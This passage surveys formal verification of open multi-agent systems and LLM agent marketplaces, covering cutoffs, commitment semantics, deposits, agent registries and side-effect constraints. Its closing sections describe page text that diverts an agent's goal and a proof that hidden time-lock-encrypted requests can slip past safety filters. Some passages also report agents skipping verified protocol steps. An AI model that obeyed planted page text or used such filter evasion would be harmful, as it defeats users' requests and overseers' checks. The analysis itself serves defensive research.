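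They again add "wait" and "dead" to the template, but a cutoff for the original system may fail for the modified one, because newcomers can make new behaviour possible. They prove that the cutoff carries over if the template meets a condition. An agent in its initial state must be able to perform all the actions that everyone takes together, and no others. Each of these actions must also be available in exactly one other state and lead to the same state from both. A newcomer then can't block a joint action, and after the first one it is in the same state as everybody else. A bidder who enters an auction between rounds is in this position if the start of the next round puts old and new bidders in the same state.

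The procedure has four steps:

1. Apply existing methods for fixed populations to the modified system, and return their answer if they give one.
2. Otherwise, look for a cutoff c for the original system and check the condition on newcomers.
3. If both succeed, check the modified system with 0, 1, …, c agents. The property holds for every population exactly when it holds for all of these.
4. If either fails, return "undefined".

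The procedure is sound but incomplete: every yes or no is correct, but for some systems it gives neither.

### Trains and a tunnel

A standard example has any number of trains sharing a tunnel that holds only one at a time. The trains follow this template:

| State | Actions the train may choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outside (initial) | Wait, approach | "Approach" leads to "entering" if the light is green and all other trains wait |
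| Entering | Enter | The train is in the tunnel |
| Tunnel | Wait, exit | "Exit" leads outside |

The environment is a controller with a light. The light starts green, turns red when a train enters and turns green again when a train exits.

Mutual exclusion, the property that two trains are never in the tunnel together, is simple enough to prove by hand. Consider a slightly stronger claim: at most one train is entering or in the tunnel, and the light is red whenever a train is in the tunnel. This is true at the start, when there are no trains, and every possible change preserves it:

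- A train can start entering only on green, so the tunnel is empty. All other trains must be waiting, which a train in the state "entering" can't do, so no other train is entering.
- When the train goes in, the light turns red. No other train can start entering in the same round, because the first train isn't waiting.
- When the train exits, the light turns green, and the tunnel is empty.
- A train that joins starts outside, and a train that leaves the system only reduces the count.

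The argument holds for any number of trains, but it doesn't show that any train gets through. Read literally, the published rule keeps a lone train outside forever, because it requires the set of the other trains' actions to be {wait}, and with no other trains that set is empty. This error doesn't affect the proof, since a train that never enters the tunnel can't collide with anything.

Kouvaros and colleagues ran MCMAS-OP on an interleaved version of the example. The tool built a model with 45 reachable states in 0.0023 seconds. It confirmed mutual exclusion and that the light is red whenever a train is in the tunnel. It rejected the property that a red light eventually turns green, because a train can leave the system while in the tunnel without ever performing "exit", which leaves the light red forever.

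This failure can also happen because the published template lets a train wait in the tunnel forever. A designer could require every train to exit eventually, but can't forbid departures, because an open system lets any agent leave at any moment. A timer that resets the light would let other trains through, but it would cause a collision if the train in the tunnel were only slow. A shop that reserves its last laptop for a buyer's agent faces the same choice if the agent stops responding. It can hold the laptop indefinitely, or sell it to someone else and risk a late payment from the first buyer.

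Both examples are small, and Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, the page that distributes MCMAS-OP, describes it as experimental.

### Counting the agents on each side

In an open interpreted system, an agent can't react to how many others performed an action. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) covers systems in which only these numbers matter, such as a vote, or a market that depends on how many agents buy and how many sell. Conditions on the numbers are written in Presburger arithmetic, which uses only addition and comparison and is decidable.

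They also ask a different kind of question. Their logic extends Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), which describes what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. They divide the agents into controllable ones, which follow a joint strategy, and uncontrollable ones, which may choose any available action. The formula

⟨⟨n, m⟩⟩ G ¬captured

means that n controllable agents have a strategy that keeps "captured" false forever against m uncontrollable ones. Either number can be a variable, so a formula can also ask whether some number of defenders is enough against every number of attackers. For finite models, De Masellis and Goranko give an algorithm that answers such questions.

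In their example, a fortress has three entrances and falls if the attackers take all three on the same night. Each entrance has a full garrison, the number of defenders who can hold it against any number of attackers. With fewer defenders, the entrance falls if the attackers there outnumber them. Suppose the full garrisons are 10, 12 and 15. Ten defenders can then hold the fortress forever by all standing at the first entrance. Nine can't hold it against 12 attackers, because however the nine divide, the attackers can outnumber them by one at every entrance.

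This approach suits a buyer who distrusts the sellers, because it assumes only what actions the uncontrollable agents can take and, if needed, a limit on their number. A strategy that works against all their choices also works against dishonest or badly programmed agents. In many markets, no such strategy exists. For example, a buyer cannot force a seller to sell a laptop.

Felli and colleagues, who devised the cannon example, check only safety properties, but without cutoffs. They store the agents' states in arrays of unlimited length and describe the unsafe states by a formula, such as "some robot is at the target". Their procedure works backwards, computing the set of states from which the system can reach an unsafe state in one step, in two steps and so on. If this set comes to include an initial state, the system is unsafe. If it stops growing without including one, the system is safe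 for any number of agents. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, carries out these tests.

For interleaved systems, this procedure gives only correct answers and detects every unsafe system, but it may run forever on a safe one. It always finishes if no condition compares the data of two agents. When all agents that can act must act at once, a "safe" result is still reliable, but an "unsafe" result may be wrong. On a 2015 laptop, the procedure took 2.7 seconds to find an attack in a version of the cannon example. Running times rose steeply as Felli and colleagues added templates, because the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially.

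### What template could cover a stranger's agent

These methods allow any number of agents, but they require a description of how each type of agent behaves. Kouvaros and colleagues use a single behaviour template and note that their results extend to any finite number of templates. Felli and colleagues also require a finite list of templates. A proof about a marketplace therefore assumes that the verifier has a correct description of every type of agent that will ever join.

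Kouvaros and colleagues also assume that only finitely many agents take part in any one run. They argue that a physical system can't have more participants than somebody has built. The assumption doesn't affect whether safety properties hold, because a violation appears after finitely many steps, when only finitely many agents can have joined. But it matters for properties that require something to happen eventually. For example, when a buyer always answers the newest seller first, every seller eventually gets an answer if new sellers stop arriving, but the first seller may wait forever if they don't.

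The assumption about templates is much harder to defend for language-model agents owned by strangers. Such an agent can attempt any available action at any time, and its owner can change the model or its instructions overnight. A template that describes orderly bargaining may fit every seller so far but not the next one.

A verifier can safely assume one template, which allows every action in every state. But few useful properties hold for it, just as few hold for the model of traffic in which drivers may swerve from every side. In the tunnel example, a train could enter on red, or it could report an exit while outside the tunnel, turning the light green while another train is still inside.

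A barrier that admits one train at a time, and only on green, would prevent the first problem. Using a sensor in the tunnel instead of the trains' own reports would prevent the second. Mutual exclusion would then hold even if the trains attempted every possible action. In the formal model, this moves the restriction out of the protocol P, which describes what agents choose to do, and into the transition functions and the environment, which describe what their actions can achieve. Similarly, a marketplace operator can hold payments in escrow and reject a second reply to the same offer, whatever the sellers' agents attempt. Properties that depend on what sellers choose to do, such as whether anyone sells the user a laptop, remain unproved.

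### Verifying groups of language-model agents

Even with a fixed and known set of agents, verification becomes more expensive when several of them act together. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, collect the relevant results from complexity theory:

| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does one agent satisfy a property in a standard branching-time logic? | Polynomial in the size of its model |
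| Do several agents running together satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete in the size of the separate models |
| Can a group force a result, if every agent can observe the whole state? (ATL) | Polynomial in the size of the joint model and the formula |
| Can it force a result that needs a more complex formula? (ATL*) | 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow doubly exponentially |
| Can it force a result, if agents have private information and remember everything? (ATL) | Undecidable |

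ATL's polynomial complexity applies to a joint model that somebody has already built, and the size of that model can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For example, ten agents with ten states each can have ten billion joint states. Dantas and colleagues also list the complexity as polynomial in the number of agents, but this too assumes that the joint model already exists.

Dantas and colleagues consider the undecidable case the realistic one, because language-model agents don't observe each other's internal reasoning. The undecidability result also requires that strategies can depend on the entire past, however long. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it may be fair to assume limited memory, but the limit is so large that verification may still be impractical.

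In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) use limited memory to make such problems decidable. They also allow for errors in the model's probabilities. In one example, two companies share a river, and each can treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its wastewater, the quality rises or falls with equal probability. Berthon and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether a group has a strategy that works even if every such probability is wrong by up to a fixed amount, but they assume a fixed, finite set of agents.

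Researchers who verify language-model agents have made little use of this theory so far. Among the 38 studies Dantas and colleagues reviewed, two verified systems of several agents. One concerned robots in a factory, and the other was a general framework for agent safety. Both represented the whole system as a single automaton, and neither used ATL to check what some agents could do against the others.

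*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to verifying agents that act independently. In this system, a language model writes a protocol for a team of three to seven agents, including the messages they may exchange and the locks that stop two of them from changing the same resource at once. A model checker then explores every order of events, within limits on how many messages can wait in a queue. Where the protocol leaves a decision to an agent, such as whether to approve a draft, the checker tries every option. If it finds a fault, the language model receives the sequence of events that led to it and repairs the protocol.

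All 48 test protocols eventually passed, 62.5% of them at the first attempt, and no check took more than a minute. The checker showed that the protocols had no deadlocks, in which agents wait for one another forever. In one protocol with seven agents, it found that a central agent could finish while another was still revising its work, leaving three others stuck. This resembles the train that leaves the system while still inside the tunnel. After two repairs, the checker examined 7.7 million states and found no faults.

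Xia and colleagues then gave each agent its part of the protocol as instructions and ran the teams. With unverified versions of the protocols, 31.1% of runs ended in deadlock or in livelock, in which agents keep acting without making progress, compared with 14.1% with the verified versions. The model checker had not ruled out livelock, so the livelocked runs don't contradict the proofs. But agents also deadlocked while using protocols proven free of deadlock, because they did not follow the steps in the verified order. The monitor rejected messages and locks that the protocol did not include, but did not check the order of the steps.

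This is strong evidence against relying on templates for strangers' agents. The template was wrong often enough to matter even though the designers controlled the agents' instructions and the agents had no reason to deviate from them. Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could also track each agent's place in the protocol. It could then block steps taken out of order, including those of a stranger's agent. But a monitor that only blocks actions can't make an agent take its next step, so an agent that stops responding could still leave the others waiting.

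Other work puts the guarantee in the software that the agents share. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs that a program detects four types of conflict from a record of what each agent read and wrote. In one example, an agent reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds writing a booking request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the old date. The program doesn't need a template of how agents make decisions, but the proofs assume that a model always produces the same output from the same input, which is often false in deployed systems.

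*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) concerns agents that bargain over A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Its software checks conditions on individual messages during the negotiation and does not try to prove anything about all possible negotiations. These checks don't require a limit on the number of sellers or a template of their behaviour, but they cover only what the messages contain, not whether it is true.

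## Theory: assumptions about what other agents believe and intend

The purchasing example assumes that sellers' agents follow the bargaining protocol and that sellers say what they believe. A marketplace operator can enforce the protocol, for example by rejecting a second reply to the same offer, but it can't make sellers honest. In the 1990s, researchers tried to make this kind of honesty part of a technical standard. They stated the requirement precisely, but critics pointed out that nobody could check whether an agent met it.

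### A standard that required sincerity

An agent communication language is a set of message types, such as "inform", "request" and "agree", with a defined meaning for each, so that agents from different companies can work together. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, developed one as an industry standard. In the version that FIPA (2002) published, "agent i informs agent j that φ" has a precondition and an intended effect:

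- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that the sender, i, believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that the receiver, j, believes φ or believes its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but leans one way. The sender must believe φ and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The accompanying text adds that the sender intends the receiver to believe φ, and describes such a sender as sincere. The receiver may conclude that the sender believes φ. Whether the receiver also believes φ depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability.

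Agents don't have to support "inform", but any agent that does must follow this definition. A seller's agent that calls a battery healthy while believing it is failing therefore violates the standard. FIPA defined many other message types in terms of "inform". Agreeing to an action, for example, means informing the other agent that one intends to do it. An intermediary that relays a claim in the standard's strong form must also believe it, which is a demanding requirement for a marketplace that carries thousands of product descriptions.

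The definitions constrain an agent only at the moment it sends a message. A seller that sincerely agrees to sell a laptop and changes its mind an hour later has used "agree" correctly, even if the buyer has turned down every other offer in the meantime.

In a footnote, FIPA conceded that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but put these cases outside the specification's scope. Such cases are common in bargaining. For example, a buyer's agent with a limit of $600 violates the definition of "inform" if it writes "I can't go above $500" to keep its limit private.

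### Why nobody could check conformance

Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked how an outsider could tell whether an agent conforms to such a standard. The condition "the sender believes φ" specifies the sender, so checking it ought to be ordinary program verification. Wooldridge called a language verifiable if an algorithm can decide, from the text of an agent's program, whether the agent meets the language's conditions on the messages it sends.

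The outsider therefore needs the program, which a rival company has good reason to keep secret. Even with the program, the outsider needs a rule for reading beliefs from its states. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, restated the central objection that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to programs, so nobody could verify that a program had the right ones. A variable called "battery_ok" doesn't establish that the program believes the battery is OK, because the program may ignore the variable when it chooses an action.

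Wooldridge's remedy was to replace belief with knowledge, in the same technical sense as for the robots on their tracks. Here, an agent's state consists of its program's memory and its position in the code. The condition on "inform" becomes:

doᵢ(inform φ) ⇒ Kᵢφ

That is, whenever agent i informs another agent of φ, i knows φ. To show that a proof is possible, Wooldridge gives a short program with a variable x. The program sets x to 5 and promises not to announce "x is greater than 6" until x is 7. It then adds 1 to x repeatedly until x is greater than 6, and makes the announcement. The program can make the announcement only when x is greater than 6, and it knows the value of its own variable, so it knows the announcement is true. It also keeps its promise, because the first value above 6 is 7.

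This condition is precise, and an outsider with the code can check it, at least for small programs. In the verifiable languages of the 1998 paper, the problem is co-NP-complete, so checking a large program may take impractically long. The condition is also stricter than honesty, because knowledge in this sense implies truth, so a seller who honestly repeats a faulty battery reading violates it. And since the battery isn't a variable in the seller's program, a proof that the program knows the battery's condition has to assume that the sensor is accurate. This replaces an assumption about the seller's mind with one about its equipment, which somebody could test, but only with the seller's cooperation.

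A language-model agent fails Wooldridge's condition almost by construction, because the model can write any claim in any state. It could pass only if other software blocked every claim the agent didn't know to be true.

### Meanings that don't depend on the sender's mind

Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* drew the more radical conclusion that the meaning of communication can't depend on private states alone, because communication is public. In an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid even if the person didn't mean to make one. Clicking "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge to the customer's card, whatever the customer was thinking. Singh also objected that agents in an open system come from different designers and serve different interests, and that others can't inspect how an agent works. Even full knowledge of its construction would not determine a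 unique set of beliefs and intentions.

Singh therefore defines messages by the commitments they create. A commitment C(x, y, G, p) has a debtor x, who makes it, a creditor y, to whom x makes it, and a context G, the group or system within which it applies. Its content is p. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh distinguishes three claims that a speaker makes with every message, and turns each into a commitment. The table omits G where it is only the context:

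| Claim | x informs y that p | x promises y that p |
|---|---|---|
| The content is true | C(x, y, p) | C(x, y, RFp) |
| The speaker is sincere | C(x, y, xBp) | C(x, y, xIFp) |
| The speaker is in a position to say it | C(x, G, inform(x, y, p) ⇝ p) | C(x, G, promise(x, y, p) ⇝ RFp) |

RFp means that p will happen at some point in the actual future, xBp means that x believes p, and xIFp means that x intends p to happen eventually. The bottom row contains commitments to the whole group: if x says p, then p is true, and if x promises p, then p will happen.

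The table still includes sincerity, but as something the speaker can be held to. Singh accepts that agents in an open system can't safely determine whether another agent is sincere, though contradictory statements sometimes reveal a liar. The top row is more useful to a buyer. If a seller states that a battery holds 80% of its original capacity and a test shows 50%, the seller has broken a commitment, whatever it believed.

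Like the rule that a laptop must arrive eventually, a promise needs a deadline, such as "by Friday", before a record can show a breach. Commitment semantics doesn't require anything to force the delivery. Singh lets agents break any commitment and uses further commitments, which he calls metacommitments, to settle what the debtor then owes, such as a refund.

By 2011 specialists had largely settled the dispute. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), nine researchers, including Singh, agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems must rest on social concepts and that FIPA's definitions are unsuitable there. They also agreed that commitments are important, but Jones and Artikis doubted that commitments are enough. These two also criticised FIPA's approach for neglecting competition and deceit. Dignum, another of the nine, warned that protocols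 based on meaning require more computation.

Public commitments also raise a problem that private beliefs did not. Messages can cross in transit, so a customer may have seen messages that imply a merchant owes a delivery, while the merchant has seen messages that imply the opposite. Chopra and Singh developed rules for handling commitments so that such disagreements don't arise. Without such rules or a shared record, two honest agents can each accuse the other of a breach.

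### Institutions that admit only lawful moves

Commitments make a breach visible afterwards. A system can also prevent some breaches by routing every participant's actions through a component that passes on only those the rules allow. Researchers call such a system an electronic institution. For example, a bid made after an auction closes never reaches the auctioneer.

The rules have to cover more than the order of messages. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti describe an artificial institution with four parts: definitions of its concepts, authorisations that determine who may perform an action, conventions for how to perform it, and norms. An authorisation might allow only the owner of a listing to accept an offer on it, and a convention might specify which message counts as acceptance. Their message types have a syntax compatible with FIPA's, but they define each type by its effects on commitments.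 Developers could therefore keep the form of FIPA's messages while dropping the conditions on what the sender believes and intends.

*Law-Governed Interaction* (Minsky and Ungureanu) addresses systems whose parts belong to different organisations with little or no knowledge of one another. Participants exchange messages under an explicit set of rules, the "law", which mediating components enforce. *Decentralized Regulation of Distributed Systems* (Minsky, 2007) emphasises that enforcement is decentralised, so it can scale to large systems, and that the law can take past events into account. The enforcement mechanism, implemented in software called Moses, is separate from the law, so the same software can enforce different laws. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) applies the same idea in a framework that controls both a system's internal messages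 and its exchanges with the outside world, without knowledge of the participants' code.

This removes Wooldridge's obstacle, because nobody needs to read a seller's program. It also makes agent templates unnecessary for any property that the law alone can guarantee. But the mediating components are monitors, so they still depend on complete mediation and can't make an agent act. The buyer must also trust whoever runs the component that handles the seller's messages, since a seller that ran it could stop enforcing the law.

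### A deposit in place of sincerity

In the purchasing example, the user could replace "the seller is sincere" with "the seller has posted a deposit and is committed to delivery by Friday". Suppose the marketplace requires a $100 deposit from each seller for each listing, and the laptop costs $430 including shipping. The record might look like this:

| Day | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The seller posts $100 and offers delivery by Friday if the buyer pays by Tuesday | The seller has a conditional commitment |
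| Tuesday | The buyer's agent pays $430 into escrow | The seller must deliver by Friday |
| Wednesday | The seller tries to accept another buyer's offer on the same listing | The marketplace rejects the message |
| Friday, midnight | The courier has reported no delivery | The marketplace returns the $430 and pays the buyer the $100 deposit |

The buyer now has a guarantee that either the courier reports a delivery by Friday or the user receives $530. The guarantee makes no reference to anyone's beliefs, and it holds for any number of sellers because each listing has its own deposit. It depends on the marketplace keeping the money safe and following its own rules, and on the courier reporting accurately and on time.

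This gives the buyer much of what it wanted from assuming that sellers follow the bargaining protocol. A seller can still back out after its rivals have left, by selling the laptop elsewhere and not shipping it. If another buyer offers $600 outside the marketplace, the seller gains $170 and loses the $100 deposit, so a seller interested only in money will accept. A $200 deposit would deter that seller, but perhaps not one who wants to keep the laptop or whose agent has malfunctioned. Deterrence therefore still depends on an assumption about what sellers want. If a replacement costs the user $500, the $100 deposit covers the extra $70 whatever the seller's reasons were, so compensation doesn't depend on that assumption.

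A seller can deliver a laptop on time but with a failing battery, so honesty about the laptop needs a separate commitment. The listing could state that the battery holds at least 80% of its original capacity, and the seller would lose the deposit if a repair shop measured less within a week. The marketplace would have to hold the deposit for that week, and perhaps the payment as well, since the $100 deposit may not cover the difference in value. It would also need a way to check that the buyer hadn't swapped the battery.

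The commitment doesn't provide everything that sincerity would. A sincere seller who writes "like new" means that the hinge, the keyboard and everything else are in good condition, while the commitment covers only what somebody has listed and can measure. The rules also treat an honest mistake like a lie, and an honest seller loses the deposit if the courier loses the parcel. Someone selling one old laptop may be unable to spare the $100 deposit or unwilling to risk it, so the deposit will keep out some honest sellers as well as dishonest ones.

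An operator must hold the deposits, keep the record, settle disputes and decide whose reports count as evidence. In Singh's scheme the context can enter into commitments, so the marketplace can owe the buyer the $530. If the marketplace doesn't pay, the buyer needs another institution, such as a court. The buyer now relies on an assumption about one operator instead of an assumption about every seller. That is usually better, because the operator stays in business from one sale to the next and buyers can look at how it has behaved, but the advantage is smaller if the operator also sells laptops.

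### Identity, registration and message checks

A deposit or a record of past breaches is of little use if the marketplace can't tell which seller it belongs to. Many proposals for networks of language-model agents therefore start with identity. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) name four things an open network of agents needs: standard protocols, registration and discovery of agents, vetting of the resources they use, and governance. They treat registration and vetting as separate tasks, since correctly identifying an agent doesn't show whether it is safe to deal with.

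OpenAgenet is a detailed proposal for the first of these tasks, with a prototype and a public pilot. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper*, divides the work among several parties so that no single one has to be trusted for everything:

- A registrar checks the evidence that an applicant supplies.
- A service called Root verifies the application, accepts or rejects that version of the agent's identity, and publishes a signed record.
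- A discovery service answers searches with signed results, but only in the fields for which it has authorisation. One that lists manufacturing agents may not list medical ones.
- An agent that receives a request checks a signature tied to the sender, the recipient, the content and the time.

A committee can decide which registrars and discovery services may operate, with the decisions recorded on a blockchain. Root enforces those decisions and issues the matching credentials. A service needs both a valid credential and active status in the committee's records.

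These checks let a buyer's agent confirm that a message came from a seller with a current registration. They don't cover what the seller says or does after that. Xu leaves the content of tasks to other protocols, such as A2A. Registration helps the deposit scheme most if registrars find out who controls each agent. Otherwise a seller with a bad record can return under a new name just by posting another deposit.

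A2A has a similar gap. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, more than 150 organisations have adopted it, and version 1.0 lets agents sign the "cards" that describe them, which makes impersonation harder. The protocol covers how agents find each other and exchange messages, but it has no rules about whether a negotiation is fair or efficient. The paper's software adds rules for the form of offers, counter-offers and acceptances, for whose turn it is and for when the negotiation ends, and it checks each message before the other agent receives it.

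In tests with two language models and 30 negotiations per condition, every negotiation under a structured protocol ended in agreement. Without the protocol, about 97% ended in agreement for one model and 93.3% for the other, so the protocol raised the success rate only slightly. Checking the messages also reduced the variation in outcomes. In another task, three agents had to divide goods fairly and succeeded in only 4.2% of attempts, so the good results for two parties may not extend to larger groups.

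The paper's auction experiment concerns agents' intentions more directly. In a sealed-bid auction for one item where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it. A lower bid risks losing a worthwhile purchase, and a higher one risks paying too much. This theorem is about incentives, so it predicts honest bids only from agents that pursue their own interest and work out how to do so. One model bid its exact valuation in every trial. The other did so in 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close, and the item still always went to the agent that valued it most.

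The researchers could recognise a truthful bid because they had assigned the valuations themselves. In a real auction the valuation is private, so checking messages can show that a bid is well formed and on time, but not that it is truthful. The result also shows the weakness of replacing the assumption "sellers are honest" with "honesty pays, and sellers do what pays". Both are assumptions about what goes on inside the other agent, and here the accuracy of the second depended on which model the agent used.

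### Who may impose the rules

All these schemes need somebody to write the rules and exclude those who break them, and an open network may have nobody entitled to do so. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by the governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment. In open environments, agents use public infrastructure with no central authority, and any governance emerges from many separate bodies. The marketplace with deposits is federated. A buyer's agent that contacts a stranger's agent over the public internet is in an open environment, where its owner cannot apply most of the controls.

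Proponents answer that rules don't need a single authority. Chopra and colleagues include Singh's proposal to abandon a single general-purpose language for all agents. Different communities would develop their own standards, and researchers would supply a rigorous method for doing so. An agent that joins a community accepts its commitments, and this consent entitles the community to enforce them. Xu also envisages many domains, each with its own governance and Root service, connected by agreements without a global authority. Minsky's decentralised enforcement also removes the need for a central server.

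The answer is convincing for agents that want to join. A seller who needs customers will accept a marketplace's rules if enough buyers insist on them, much as shops accept card companies' terms. But decentralised enforcement only determines who applies the rules, and someone still has to write them. Communities with different rules also have to agree on whose record counts when a member of one cheats a member of another, and Xu's agreements between domains would be an addition to the current design.

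Consent also doesn't bind anyone who stays outside the community. If the buyer's agent finds the same laptop for $350 on a site that belongs to no such community, there is no deposit to claim and nobody to rule on a breach. The user can still tell the agent to buy only from sellers who have posted a deposit. A monitor can enforce that rule because it concerns the agent's own payments, but the agent will then miss the cheaper laptop even if its seller is honest.

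## Theory: assumptions about text, people and side effects that resist statement

A deposit lets a buyer rely on payments and delivery reports instead of on a seller's honesty. Some other assumptions have no such substitute, because nobody has found a useful way to state them. One is that the purchasing agent will cause no harmful side effects, which is hard to state because designers can't describe effects they didn't foresee. Another is that no page contains text that changes the agent's goal, but whether a text does this depends on the agent. A third is that people will go on behaving as they did during testing, but people change what they do in response to the agent.

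### Side effects outside the vocabulary

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how a software agent could avoid doing harm while carrying out an order. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable files. The user didn't mention those files, and no user could list everything to avoid in every order. Weld and Etzioni therefore proposed two kinds of constraint that apply to every task.

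The first, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make a condition C false. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every choice θ of the objects that C refers to,

W₀ ⊨ Cθ ⇒ Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ, for every j from 1 to n

where ⊨ means "implies". For example, C might be "file f is on tape or f still exists", which lets the agent delete a file only after backing it up. The constraint covers only new damage, so the agent need not repair conditions that were already false. Any set of these constraints is consistent, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

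The second, restore(C), lets the agent break a condition temporarily. With G as the user's goal, it requires

W₀ ⊨ Cθ ⇒ (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

Under a restore constraint, an agent may uncompress old mail to search it but must compress it again before finishing, unless the user's order requires uncompressed mail. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's order, and the order overrides a restore constraint. In Schneider's terms, dont-disturb is a safety property but restore is not, because a later action can repair a breach of restore. A monitor that halts the agent halfway may leave the mail uncompressed.

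Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's listed effects with each dont-disturb constraint. If an effect threatens a constraint, the planner can show that the effect was already true at the start, avoid the circumstances in which the action has that effect, take a precaution such as making a backup, or look for a different action. Each comparison is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

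The comparison works only if the list of effects is complete. Weld and Etzioni require each action's description to list every condition the action changes. They also assume that the agent knows the initial state completely, that actions have predictable effects and that nothing else changes the world. Suppose the description of "pay" lists only a lower bank balance, but one shop's checkout also starts a monthly subscription. The constraint "don't start subscriptions" then gives the user no protection, because no listed effect conflicts with it. More constraints can't make up for an effect the designer left out, although they help when the user has forgotten to forbid something.

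Side effects are much easier to specify inside a closed system. In a shop's database, every direct effect of a call is a change to some record, so a designer can write "no record changes except this reservation and this refund" without foreseeing any particular accident. The database defines the terms this rule needs, but it has none for events outside it, such as what a seller does with the user's address. A designer can therefore narrow the interface to reduce the number of effects that can't be named, but an agent that buys from strangers will always have some.

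Constraining an agent's effects on people also requires knowing what those people want. Weld and Etzioni considered extending their constraints so that an agent would clean up after a user or stop the user from doing damage. They recognized that an agent that did not represent the user's goals might undo deliberate work, or tidy up while the user was still busy. They left open how to relax their assumptions of complete information and a static world.

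### Text that diverts the model

"No page contains text that changes the agent's goal" looks like a statement about pages. To make it precise, let M be the language model, u the user's request and p a page. The pages to exclude are

D(M, u) = {p : M, given u and p, abandons u because of something in p}

The definition depends on the model M, and there is no obvious way to remove that dependence, because a page may divert one model and have no effect on another. The assumption can therefore become false when a developer updates the model, even if no web page has changed.

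An assumption about a sensor doesn't have this problem, because it makes sense without reference to the program that uses the reading. Take the assumption that a rangefinder's reading is within 5 centimetres of the true distance. An engineer can check it with a tape measure before anyone has written the controller, and the result still holds after somebody replaces the controller, even if the new one needs a more accurate sensor.

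The assumption about pages is also nearly circular, like "assume the agent never overspends", because it is almost the same as the claim the user wants proved, that the agent will keep to the request.

Definitions of safe text that leave out the model exclude text the agent needs and allow text that can mislead it. "No page contains commands" rules out "enter your postcode" and "add to basket", which the agent has to follow to buy anything. It permits "the user has raised the budget to $900", which contains no command but may cause the agent to overpay. Grammar can't separate these cases, because what matters is whether the text's author has the authority to change the task.

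Two kinds of precise statement remain possible. A tester can fix one version of the model, run it on a sample of pages and count how often it abandons the request. The result depends on both the model and the pages, so the tester has to repeat the test after each update. Or a designer can adopt a stronger condition that doesn't mention the model, for example that the agent receives only a numerical price from each page. Software can enforce this, and a number can't contain an instruction to buy from a particular shop, but the agent then can't read the battery's description. Experiments with restricted interfaces measure how much such defences limit what agents can do.

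### How much a filter can detect

A developer might hope to avoid defining harmful text by training a filter to recognise it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter works. They write about users' prompts, but a page reaches the model as input in the same way. Their main theorem has the following premises:

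- Time-lock puzzles exist. The author of such a puzzle can make it quickly, but anyone else needs a chosen amount of time to solve it, even with many processors.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter's developers can query the model during training, but in operation the filter has no full access to the model's weights.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
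- The model is one that the proof constructs for the purpose.

Under these premises, an attacker can write prompts that make the model produce harmful output and that the filter can't distinguish from harmless ones.

The puzzle is to compute r^(2ᵗ) modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77. Someone who doesn't know the factors has to start with 2 and square ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 at each step, and ends with 16. The puzzle's author knows the factors and can first reduce the exponent modulo (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and a large t, the author's method is still fast, while everyone else needs t squarings, one after another.

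The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary-looking text. A language model chooses each word partly by random numbers, so the attacker can generate harmless text using the bits of the hidden message, which look random, in place of those numbers. The constructed model recovers the bits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the text from ordinary text.

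Ball and colleagues prove related results with other premises:

| What the filter examines | Cryptographic premise | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those significantly faster than the model |
| Prompts, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All that run in polynomial time |
| Prompts, when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
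| Outputs, when neither the model nor the filter can consult the true measure of harm | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient ones, including some slower than the model |

In the last case, the proof constructs both the model and the measure of harm. An output counts as harmful if it contains a hidden message of the right kind, which the filter can't find.

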